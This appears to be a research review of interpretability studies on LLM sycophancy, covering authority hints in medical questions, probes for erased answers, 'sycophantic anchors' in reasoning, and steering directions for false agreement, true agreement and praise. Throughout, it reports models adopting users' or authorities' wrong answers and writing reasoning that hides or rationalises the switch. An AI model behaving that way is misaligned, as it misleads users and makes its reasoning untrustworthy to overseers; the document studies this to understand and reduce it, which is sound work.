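Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that the correct answer is erased. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from US medical licensing exams. After the four options, they added a one-line hint that attributed a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The wrong answer was the same whichever person the hint named. The models had to reply immediately with a letter.

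On questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy under the physician's hint fell to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. The paper compares these figures with an unhinted baseline of about 60%, which must cover all the questions, since the baseline on the selected ones is 100% by definition. If the hinted figures also cover all the questions, accuracy fell from about 60% rather than from 100%. Hints from less senior people had less influence. In Gemma, the chief resident's hint changed 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68.

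Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer from which the hinted letter's probability stayed at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. They call this the peak layer and place it at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

Joswin and colleagues then trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe to read the correct letter from the last token in runs without a hint, and applied both unchanged to runs with the physician's hint. On the questions where Gemma gave way, both probes fell from above 0.9 accuracy to about 0.05 after the peak layer, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four letters. On questions where Gemma resisted the hint, the probes still worked almost perfectly. The other two models showed the same pattern. The researchers reason that the neural network probe should have found the correct answer if the model had only moved it into a different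 form, and they conclude that the model had erased it.

### Why a score below chance does not show erasure

If the correct answer had disappeared and nothing had replaced it, the probes would have scored about 0.25. A score of 0.05 means that they consistently identified some other letter. Joswin and colleagues write that the hinted answer now occupies the subspace in which the probes had learned to find the correct one. But this describes a replacement at only one token. The model could still hold the correct answer at other tokens, or at the same token in a form the probes had not learned.

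The probes may have learned to read the letter that the model was about to give. On these questions, that was the correct letter when there was no hint, so the probes would score highly. When the model gave way, it was the hinted letter, so they would score close to zero. When the model resisted, it was the correct letter, so they would score highly again. Joswin and colleagues report these three results, which could therefore occur even if the model lost no knowledge. The neural network has the same problem because it was trained on the same unhinted runs, where the coming letter was the easiest thing to read.

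The depth of the collapse supports the same conclusion. Llama's peak layer, 17, is also where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins, the step that writes an answer letter to the last token. In their label-swapped prompts, where helium moves from D to B, a probe's score against D would drop to nearly zero even though the model's knowledge had not changed.

This reading fits less well with the cases where a hint from a student or resident had changed the answer. There the probes failed less completely, although the model still gave the hinted letter. The model may have favored that letter by a smaller margin in these cases, leaving both letters partly readable. The samples were also small, and Joswin and colleagues describe the results as noisy.

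The order of the prompt is a stronger argument against erasure. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) traced how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions without hints. At the line break after the last option, a probe could already identify the option the model would choose. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, this probe still found the chosen option's position in the list but not its new letter, which became readable only just before the reply. The models seem to choose an option first and attach a letter to it later.

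In Joswin and colleagues' prompt, the hint comes after the options. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the options are identical with and without the hint. If Qwen3-8B had identified the correct option by the end of the list, the physician's hint could not have erased that information from those activations, and at most could have kept it from influencing later tokens.

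It is less clear whether later tokens use the signal for the winning option. When Wong and colleagues patched that signal at the end of the list, the reply barely changed. Patching a simpler signal, for whether each option was correct, had more effect. It recovered 75% to 87% of the difference between two prompts in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen, provided the researchers matched the options by letter rather than by text.

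### Correct reasoning, wrong letter

An example from Joswin and colleagues' own paper is also hard to reconcile with erasure. The question asks what the urine of a man with type 1 diabetes would show after three days without insulin. Asked to reason step by step without a hint, Gemma diagnosed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It worked out that pH and bicarbonate would be low and ammonium and potassium high, and chose option A, which lists those findings. When the physician's hint favoured C, Gemma produced the same reasoning but then chose C, in which bicarbonate is raised and ammonium is normal.

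The model clearly had the medical knowledge, since it had just written it down. It went wrong only in choosing an answer letter from its findings. Joswin and colleagues call this "knowledge misdirection", which describes the case better than "erasure" does. But they chose the example because it is easy to follow, and they do not report how often such cases occur. In another of their examples, the hint changed the reasoning itself. Qwen had correctly linked a newborn's caramel-like smell to maple syrup urine disease, but under a misleading hint it linked the smell to a different disorder that fit the hinted answer.

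### What the added vectors show

Joswin and colleagues also tried to isolate the hint's effect. For each question q, they subtracted the last token's activation without a hint from its activation with the physician's hint, both at the peak layer:

v(q) = h(q, physician) − h(q, no hint)

Adding v(q) to the unhinted run produced the hinted answer in 63% to 82% of the cases where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer. Adding the average of these vectors over all questions produced it in 7% or less, no better than adding a random vector. The researchers conclude that the signal is specific to each question and that no general "trust this source more" direction exists.

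The algebra suggests a simpler explanation. Adding v(q) to the unhinted activation gives back h(q, physician), so the first test is ordinary activation patching at the last token. It shows that most of the hint's effect has reached that token by the peak layer. Part of v(q) will be the code for the hinted letter minus the code for the correct one. Sun and colleagues found that in one of Llama-3-8B's decision heads, the codes for the four options lie at the corners of a pyramid. If each letter is correct about as often as it is hinted, these differences cancel when v(q) is averaged over questions. The remaining vector doesn't encode a particular letter, so it could not push the model towards one. Averaging v(q) separately for each pair of correct and hinted letters would test this.

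Two of the same researchers had earlier found a general direction that, when subtracted, made a model less susceptible to misleading experts. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) computed this direction by averaging the difference between correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, with no hints in the prompts. In the later study, an average "authority" vector (physician minus first-year student) had a negligible effect, even on prompts that contained a hint. However, the researchers added it at the peak layer, and the model may already have processed the source's authority by then.

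### An experiment that could decide the matter

The most useful change would be to train the probe on the runs where the model gave way. Joswin and colleagues used only probes that were fitted once and applied unchanged, which *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls frozen probes. In the failed runs, the model never gives the correct letter, so a probe refitted on them could not succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to give.

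*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the correct answer survives a different kind of error, in which a model picks the wrong one of about 50 candidate values. A probe trained on the final layer in these failed trials recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

A version for sycophancy would need a few precautions. The hinted option is always wrong, so a probe could score one in three just by ruling it out, and that should be the baseline. The probe should identify the correct option's text rather than its letter, on questions it has not seen. The probe could also learn some medicine from its own training data. *Legible Failures* (2026) avoids a related problem by using questions whose answers come only from the prompt and change at random on every trial. The researchers should also run each question with the hint before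 the options, because only then could the hint alter what the model stores at the options.

If such a probe failed at every token and layer after the hint, erasure would become much more plausible, at least at those tokens. If it succeeded, the researchers would still need to strengthen the signal it found and see whether the model went back to the correct answer.

Existing results come close to this test but do not settle the question. Disabling Chen and colleagues' opinion heads restores many correct answers, but it works by preventing the override, so it cannot show what remains after one. Their probes could also read the original answer from several heads after the user had asked "Are you sure?", but by then the model's first answer is part of the conversation, and those heads might be copying it.

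The private-grader test by Shapira and colleagues rules out one simple form of suppression, in which models only withhold the correct answer from the user. In that case, the answer should have reappeared when the user could not see the reply, but it mostly did not. The researchers checked that the models understood who would see the reply, partly by adding a points game in which the best move depended on who would see it. A model could still suppress the answer through a process that runs regardless of who is reading.

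### Why expertise mattered in one study and not in another

Wang and colleagues concluded that a user's claimed expertise makes almost no difference, while Joswin and colleagues found that a source's rank makes a very large one. Joswin and colleagues give three reasons for the discrepancy. Their hints used recognised professional titles, whereas Wang and colleagues described levels of skill, as in "a junior in machine learning". The titles always suited the medical questions, while the claimed skills often had nothing to do with the subject. The hints also came from a third person, whereas Wang and colleagues' users claimed expertise for themselves, which anyone can do.

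Wang and colleagues' own data support the last of these reasons. The researchers also ran each description in the third person, and the table shows the share of answers that followed the wrong opinion as the speaker's described expertise rose from beginner to advanced.

| Model | "I believe": beginner → advanced | "They believe": beginner → advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% → 39.5% | 23.5% → 34.1% |
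| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% → 45.8% | 23.9% → 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% → 61.9% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 77.9% → 77.8% | 51.4% → 60.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0% → 64.3% | 43.1% → 42.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% → 58.5% | 45.8% → 47.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2% → 88.1% | 77.0% → 70.6% |

The first four models were trained to follow instructions. None of them followed a self-described expert more often than a self-described beginner, but all four followed an expert more often than a beginner, by 6 to 11 points, when the prompt described the person in the third person. The other three models showed no consistent pattern. (Wang and colleagues put the first-person effect at no more than 4.4% in any model, but the figures for Pythia differ by 7.2 points.) So the claim that models ignore expertise applies, at most, to expertise that users claim for themselves.

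Wang and colleagues also argue that models do not represent expertise internally, because the activations for the three expertise levels overlapped in Llama's layer 32. But that is the final layer, where the activation mostly reflects the answer. If the answers hardly differ, the activations there will overlap even if earlier layers distinguished the levels.

Other experiments with third-person sources agree with the results of Joswin and colleagues. Mammen and colleagues tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. When a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered medical questions, a wrong hint lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points if it came from a first-year student and by 35.6 points if it came from a physician. The pattern did not hold for Llama-3.1-8B on algebra problems. It got only 22% right without a hint and slightly more with a wrong hint, whoever gave it. Shapira and colleagues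 told four commercial models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed the source more often when the stated accuracy was higher. When a user and an outside expert backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the expert's more often than to the user's.

The position of the hint cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues placed the opinion before the question in both versions, and expertise began to matter when they switched to the third person. Position may still help explain why the effect was much larger in Joswin and colleagues' study, as may the professional titles and how well they fit the questions. Neither group tested the same hint in both positions, so the effect of position alone is unknown.

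## Sycophancy that develops while a model reasons in writing

In most of the experiments above, the model had to answer immediately, so the switch from helium to hydrogen happened within one forward pass, a single run through the layers. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, often hundreds of words long, and each sentence becomes input for the next. A model can start by favouring the right answer, write one sentence that leans toward the user's answer, and build on it until the user's answer seems to follow from the reasoning. Patching a layer shows how the model produces one token, but not how it arrived at the text before it.

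Chance also has a larger effect. These models usually draw each token at random from the likely ones, and small differences add up over hundreds of tokens, so the same prompt can lead to the correct answer on one run and the user's answer on the next.

### Finding the sentences that commit a model

*Sycophantic Anchors* looks for the point in the text where a model commits to the user's answer. The researchers used multiple-choice science questions that each model had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts, a fairly loose filter. A wrong suggestion alone rarely changed the models' answers, so the researchers wrote five-turn conversations in which the user first describes a worry or a personal stake. In one, the user says a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation, rather than earthquakes and volcanoes, occur where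 tectonic plates meet.

To find the decisive sentences, the researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence, let the model finish it 20 times, and counted how many endings reached the correct answer:

importance of sentence k = accuracy when continuing from sentence k − 1 − accuracy when continuing from sentence k

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 5 of 20 after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence that lowers accuracy by at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, and one that raises it by at least 0.5 is a correct-reasoning anchor. In the tsunami conversation, the model favoured earthquakes and volcanoes until its fifth sentence, where it cited the destroyed village as a reason to lean toward the user's answer.

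The study covers over 200,000 continuations and four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic chains of thought contained at least one anchor of either kind, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Sycophantic anchors there clustered 5 to 15% of the way through the chain. About 41% of the sycophantic anchors gave a plausible but false argument. In another 22%, the model treated the user's suggestion as a constraint on the answer.

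The researchers conclude that sycophantic reasoning depends on single sentences while correct reasoning is spread over many. Part of that contrast may be arithmetic, because no sentence can raise accuracy by half if most continuations are already correct at the start, whereas a chain that ends in the wrong answer must lose its accuracy somewhere. The anchor labels may also follow a looser rule than the paper's formula. The paper counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 101 sycophantic chains, an average of more than 14 per chain, and a typical chain has only about 20 sentences. Accuracy can't fall by half that often unless it keeps rising in between, and the 360 correct-reasoning anchors seem too few for that.

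In another resampling experiment, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the first sentence of that reasoning, then from the first two, and so on, 100 times each. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were included, so the written reasoning passes on the bias even after the hint is removed.

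The two studies may describe different cases. Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that never mentions the hint, while the word "user" appears ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct-reasoning anchors. *Sycophantic Anchors* also leaves the user's suggestion in the prompt during resampling, so the suggestion, as well as the anchor sentence, can contribute to a drop in accuracy.

### What the probes detect

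*Sycophantic Anchors* also trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence. The probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct-reasoning ones with 74 to 85% balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally and is 50% for guessing. A small neural network predicted how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's at each sentence. Its R², the share of the variation it explained, ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. The last column compares the probes with a classifier that uses only word frequencies in the text, and this comparison sets a looser threshold of 0.2 for anchors.

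| Model | Telling the two kinds of anchor apart | R² for strength | End of prompt → anchor | Probe vs text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 0.74 | 55.1% → 72.9% | 91.9% vs 76.7% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 0.58 | 66.7% → 78.4% | 67.2% vs 75.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 0.54 | 63.2% → 74.1% | 74.0% vs 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 0.48 | 68.3% → 76.8% | 75.2% vs 72.3% |

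The activation probes did much better than the text-only classifier only in Llama. In the Qwen models, the two methods were nearly level at this threshold, although the probes led by 3 to 5 points on the strongest anchors. In Falcon, the text-only classifier led by 8.7 points. Falcon combines attention with a second kind of memory, called a state space, and the researchers suggest that the signal is there, where the probes can't detect it. As evidence, they report that layer 34 carried no signal, but Falcon's 79.3% in the table comes from that layer. A simpler possibility is that Falcon's sycophancy shows mainly in what it writes.

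The researchers measured the model's preference by appending "the answer is" and reading the probabilities of the options. The R² values for predicting this preference from the activations therefore show only that the activations contain the model's current leaning. Any model about to answer must have such a leaning in some form, whether or not it is sycophantic.

### How much the prompt settles in advance

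Probes predicted sycophancy with only 55 to 68% accuracy at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. They were 8 to 18 points more accurate at the anchor, and the researchers conclude that sycophancy builds up during generation. This conclusion fits Llama best. In the other three models, the probe was already 13 to 18 points above chance at the end of the prompt, which is more than half of its margin over chance at the anchor. Some increase was also inevitable, because the activations at the end of a given prompt are the same on every run, while the response can vary because the models sample their tokens. A probe on those activations can therefore predict at most the probability of a sycophantic response.

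*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) removed this randomness by always taking the most likely token. It tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with a hint, and excluded replies that mentioned the hint. Before any reasoning, nonlinear probes predicted with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 whether the model would switch to the hinted option. Some hints were correct, so not every switch was sycophantic. Without sampling, the prompt fully determines the outcome, so an AUROC below 1 reflects the limits of the probe and is not evidence that the outcome was still open.

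A probe can also succeed by identifying which question was asked. *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, an independent project by haliseker on 52 moral dilemmas, trained a probe to predict when a model would drop its view under disagreement. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.788, but predicting from the dilemma alone gave 0.783. After correction for this, a linear probe did little better than chance. The probes in *Sycophantic Anchors* could have a similar advantage if sentences from one conversation appeared in both the training and test data. Mirtaheri and Belkin kept their training and test questions separate.

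The prompt probably determines how likely a sycophantic answer is, and the reasoning determines whether the model gives one in a particular case. How much each contributes depends on the model and on how strongly the user pushes.

### Reasoning usually reduces sycophancy, and sometimes causes it

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, put about 3,100 factual questions to six models, telling them once to answer directly and once to think step by step. The prompt gave a wrong answer as either the user's guess or a Stanford professor's suggestion. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly without a suggestion.

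| Model | User's guess: direct → with reasoning | Professor's suggestion: direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. All six are old, and o3-mini reasons internally even when told to answer directly, so its comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning.

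Feng and colleagues also sorted the factual questions by outcome. In total, across the six models, reasoning changed 923 answers that agreed with the user's wrong guess back to the model's own answer and left 634 unchanged. It also created 444 new agreements with the wrong guess, 159 of them in Claude. Many other replies moved to a third option that was neither the model's original answer nor the user's. In Llama, reasoning raised the share of these replies from 4% to 31%. Some of them may correct an earlier mistake, but a lower sycophancy rate doesn't mean that the model has gone back to the right answer.

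When the three open models gave in to the user on factual questions, the most common pattern was inconsistency, in which the reasoning supported another answer, or none, and the conclusion then switched to the user's. Invented facts and calculation errors were less common. In one example, Qwen made an algebra mistake and arrived at 2, which was not among the options, then gave the user's 12.5 as its answer. Feng and colleagues describe such reasoning as masking sycophancy, but a reader who checked the last step would notice the switch, which is much easier to catch than a false argument that supports the user's answer throughout.

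Feng and colleagues used a tuned lens to track the change inside the model. A tuned lens learns a translation for each layer, trained so that the translated activation predicts the model's final output. This makes it more reliable than the logit lens, which has no learned translation, especially in the early layers. They stopped the reasoning at ten evenly spaced points, added "Therefore, the best answer is (", and measured the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the user's answer.

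When reasoning corrected the model, this difference favored the user at first and then shifted away. When reasoning caused the sycophancy, the difference shifted toward the user, and when the model was sycophantic both with and without reasoning, it favored the user increasingly strongly. The start and end of these curves are unsurprising, because the researchers grouped the cases by the model's answers before and after reasoning. The smooth path between them is only limited evidence that the model shifts gradually, because the average over many chains of thought would change gradually even if each chain switched abruptly at a different sentence.

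### When the reasoning and the answer come apart

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) examined five newer models that also read images, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for mismatches between their reasoning and their answers. The questions concerned clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that test for stereotypes. When a model answered correctly, the user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, ranging from a flat statement to an appeal to authority. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the tested model had given in to the user in its reasoning and whether it had done so in its answer.

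The reasoning and the answer rarely conflicted. Sound reasoning preceded the user's wrong answer in at most 0.5% of any model's replies, and sycophantic reasoning preceded the correct answer in at most 3.3%. The judges assessed the reasoning and the answer of the same reply, which may have made the two labels agree more often than they should. Still, inconsistent replies were much more common in the study by Feng and colleagues, possibly because their open models were smaller and had no special training in reasoning.

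Islam and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning determines the answer. They took questions on which a model had given in under all five kinds of pressure, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. The image and the user's claim stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote only a final answer. On the mathematical questions, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers became correct. The restored reasoning presumably contained the right conclusion, so the models may just have copied it, but this still shows that the answer usually follows the written reasoning.

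On the yes-or-no pathology questions, only 31.4% of answers became correct when the researchers inserted the model's own correct reasoning. In the other cases, the model mostly still agreed with the user. This is close to a late override, but it depended on the inserted reasoning and almost never occurred when the models wrote their own reasoning.

### An override spread over many sentences

These results mean that "late" can refer to a point in the written reasoning as well as to a layer. When a model answers at once, the user's opinion has to override the correct answer within a few layers. After a long chain of thought that argues for the user's option, the text already points to the wrong answer, so the last forward pass may have no correct answer left to override. A treatment that acts only on the final answer would then be too late, and an effective one would have to act while the model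 is writing. Treating only the final answer could still help when a model reasons correctly and then picks the hinted letter, as in the ketoacidosis example.

The corrected cases in Feng and colleagues' study also show that a model can lean toward the user's view early on and later recover. But the model may have worked the answer out again from the question, so its recovery doesn't show that the correct answer was present all along.

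None of these studies tested whether a model's activations still encode the correct answer after its written reasoning has moved away from that answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* comes closest, proposing that the model suppresses what it knows. Its evidence is that probes distinguish sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences more easily than they distinguish correct-reasoning anchors from neutral sentences, by 13.5 points in Llama and 3 to 6 points in the other models. But a signal for deferring to the user would produce the same gap, whether or not the activations still encoded the correct answer.

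One result from Mirtaheri and Belkin does bear on claims of erasure. In Qwen3-8B, a probe at layer 20 identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing midway through, then rose to 95% near the end, even though the text never mentioned the hint. The model could attend to the hint in the prompt throughout. A probe for the correct answer may likewise fail at one point in a chain of thought and succeed later, so a convincing test for erasure would have to keep probing until the end of the chain.

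## Separate directions for false agreement, true agreement and praise

A model repeats what the user said whether it accepts a wrong answer or a right one. If a single internal "agree with the user" signal caused both, weakening it would reduce genuine agreement along with sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for the two kinds of agreement, and a third for praise, in five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their evidence that the directions differ is good, but it doesn't establish what the directions represent, because a model that only tracked whether a reply agreed with the user and whether it was true would give nearly the same results.

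### Four replies to a simple sum

Each of their examples has a user's claim, a reply and a correct answer. Comparing the three gives four cases, shown here for a user who asks what 18 − 12 is.

| User's claim | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 18 − 12 = 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 18 − 12 = 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 18 − 12 = 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

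The grid needs a correct answer, so it covers factual sycophancy and has no place for opinions.

The researchers built nine datasets of about 3,900 to 8,000 items each and kept the items that passed their neutral-prompt filter. One dataset contains sums like the one above. They adapted the other eight from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's study of how models represent truth. These cover which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean, whether one number is larger or smaller than another, and general claims. Some of the eight are negated versions of others.

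The models almost never agree with a false claim on questions this easy, so their own answers would have provided too few examples of false agreement. The researchers instead wrote the replies themselves and had the models process them as if they were the assistant's turn.

To study praise, the researchers put a flattering remark such as "You are brilliant" in front of some replies, whether or not the user was right. They varied the adjectives and sentence structures so that the direction would not just reflect a few words. They also added remarks that a word-matching classifier would get wrong, such as "perfectly adequate", which contains a positive word but isn't flattery, and "terribly effective", which is strong praise. The users introduced themselves as professors, for example of mathematics at Caltech, so that calling them brilliant for a simple subtraction would be excessive even when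 they got it right.

### How the directions separate with depth

For each behaviour and layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations at the end of the reply. They chose this position after comparing it with earlier ones in Llama-3.3-70B. At the final token, the directions reached an AUROC of 0.97 on sums and 1.00 on general claims, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 two tokens earlier. Because the high scores come from finished replies, they don't show that the model had already distinguished the two forms of agreement while it was choosing an answer.

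Early layers separate agreement from disagreement but barely distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. In layers 5 to 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers' classifier recognised 19,958 of 20,000 disagreeing replies. It correctly labelled only 53% of 20,000 agreeing replies as sycophantic or genuine, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In layers 65 to 80, it labelled 93% correctly. In Qwen3-30B, the AUROC for this distinction similarly rose from about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 to above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise was easy to detect from layer 8 onward.

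To compare the behaviours, the researchers took the nine directions for each one, one from each dataset, extracted the component they had most in common, and measured the cosine between these components. In Qwen3-30B, sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, so their directions were nearly identical. The cosine fell to about 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, where the directions were close to perpendicular. From layer 35 onward, they partly realigned. The cosine between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

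The low cosines for praise are unsurprising, because unrelated features usually look close to orthogonal in a space with a few thousand dimensions. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The split between false and true agreement is more interesting, because they start out as the same direction and diverge in the middle of the network.

### Steering one behaviour at a time

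Two directions can differ without having separate effects on what a model writes. To test for separate effects, Vennemeyer and colleagues added a multiple of one behaviour's direction to the residual stream and measured how all three behaviours changed. The target effect is the absolute change in the steered behaviour. The side effect is the larger of the absolute changes in the other two.

In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.63 percentage points, and the largest side effect was 1.02 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the praise direction changed praise by 38.75 points, with a side effect of 7.89 points. The effects began around layer 20, about ten layers after the two agreement directions start to diverge.

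An earlier version of the paper divided the target effect by the side effect at each layer and averaged the ratios. This gave 36.8 for praise in Llama, whereas 38.75 divided by 7.89 is 4.9. An average of ratios can become very large if the side effect is near zero in a few layers, so the separate figures for the two effects are a better guide.

Even these figures are less decisive than they look, because without steering the models already accepted essentially all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement upward and genuine agreement downward. Suppose the model had only one direction, for agreeing with users in general. Adding it would raise sycophantic agreement but leave genuine agreement almost unchanged, because that was already near its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement but leave sycophantic agreement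 near zero. Both interventions would look selective even though they used the same direction.

A further experiment counts against this explanation. Before steering toward one behaviour, the researchers removed from its direction any part in the subspace of the other two. Steering toward sycophantic agreement remained effective and selective, though it should have stopped working if it had relied only on a component shared with genuine agreement.

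They also tested whether each behaviour could still be detected after they removed a subspace from the activations. When they removed the subspace for sycophantic agreement, its AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.55, while genuine agreement and praise remained detectable. The fall to chance follows from the method. If Π is the projection that removes a subspace containing w, then

(Πh) · w = h · (Πw) = 0

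for every example, so the score can no longer separate anything. The survival of the other behaviours is real evidence, but it mostly repeats what the cosines had shown, since a direction at right angles to the removed ones loses little. In the early layers, where the two agreement directions nearly coincide, removing one did make the other harder to detect. Fitting a new classifier to the altered activations would be a stricter test, because it could find any trace of sycophantic agreement that the original direction missed.

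### Smaller effects on harder questions

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on part of SycophancyEval, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues. The questions concern popular misconceptions. In one, the user asks what lies beneath Denver Airport and suggests it is a secret military base. The researchers used 2,451 prompts and a steering multiplier of 32, compared with 4 on their own data. The table gives shares of all replies.

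| Steering | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Toward sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Toward genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Along praise, either way | 50.0% | 6.2% |

The effects are small, but sycophantic agreement started near 50% here, so it had room to rise or fall. Steering toward genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by almost half and sycophantic agreement by less than one point. A single direction for agreeing with users would probably have raised both, so this result is better evidence for separate directions than the larger effects on the sums.

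Steering away from sycophantic agreement is a weak treatment, removing fewer than one in ten of the false agreements. Genuine agreement fell by only 0.2 points, but it started at 6.2%, so losing the same proportion as false agreement would have meant a drop of only about 0.6 points. Because these questions were unfiltered, some of the false agreements may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy. Effects were also weaker on SYCON-Bench, which tests sycophancy in multi-turn conversations.

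### Why one "sycophancy" vector still works

Other researchers have reduced sycophancy with a single direction. The persona vectors method, for example, extracts one direction for each character trait, including sycophancy. This seems to conflict with the idea that sycophancy is several things. In response, Vennemeyer and colleagues cite Nora Belrose's mathematical result that when labels mix several concepts, the difference in means still overlaps with any linear representation of those concepts that is consistent with the labels.

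If half of the replies labelled "sycophantic" contain false agreement and half contain praise, their average will contain part of each direction, and adding or subtracting it will shift both behaviours. A vector that shifts both is therefore not evidence that they share a mechanism. A component common to both behaviours can also contribute to the shift. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found that three supposed motives for agreeing share one dominant direction and differ only in smaller components.

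A coarse steering vector can also remove agreement that a model should keep. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured this in Llama-3-8B by having the user take both sides of 25 topics in turn. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats against dogs, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took. Buchan then steered the model with the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones. Agreement fell by 89% on the seven topics, but also by 14 to 20% on correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test that used only false claims would not have revealed this loss, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

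The two kinds of agreement had similar rates before steering, 93% and 96%, so Buchan looked in the activations for the reason steering affected them differently. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied distinct subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the steering direction overlapped with both about equally, so the geometry did not explain why steering reduced one much more than the other. Two kinds of agreement can have similar rates but very different margins. A model may agree that the Earth is round with far more confidence than it agrees that cats are better than dogs, and the same steering would then change fewer of its answers about the Earth.

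Buchan's distinct subspaces seem to support Vennemeyer and colleagues, but the sycophantic replies were mostly about taste, while the factual ones were about science or history. Random splits mix these subjects, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from sycophancy. The sums are better data in this respect, because the user asks the same question whether the claimed answer is 5 or 6.

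### Agreement and truth could produce the same pattern

Even with that control, sycophantic and genuine agreement still differ when a reply repeats the user's number, but only in whether the number is right. A model that represents the truth of statements could therefore separate them without representing sycophancy. Chen and colleagues made a similar objection to Pandey's comparison of correct and incorrect user opinions.

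The objection can be made precise. Suppose that the activation at the end of a reply is a baseline m, plus a vector A if the reply agrees with the user, plus a vector T if the reply is true. The averages for the four cases are then:

- sycophantic agreement: m + A
- genuine agreement: m + A + T
- correct disagreement: m + T
- incorrect disagreement: m

With equally many examples of each, subtracting the average of the other three cases gives these two directions:

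w (sycophantic agreement) = ⅔ (A − T)

w (genuine agreement) = ⅔ (A + T)

If A and T are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions depends only on their lengths:

cosine = (|A|² − |T|²) ÷ (|A|² + |T|²)

The cosine is close to 1 when T is very short, because both directions are then nearly the same as A, and it falls to 0 when T is as long as A. Applying the formula to the cosines measured in Qwen3-30B shows how strong the truth signal would have to be at each depth.

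| Layers | Measured cosine | Length of T needed, relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

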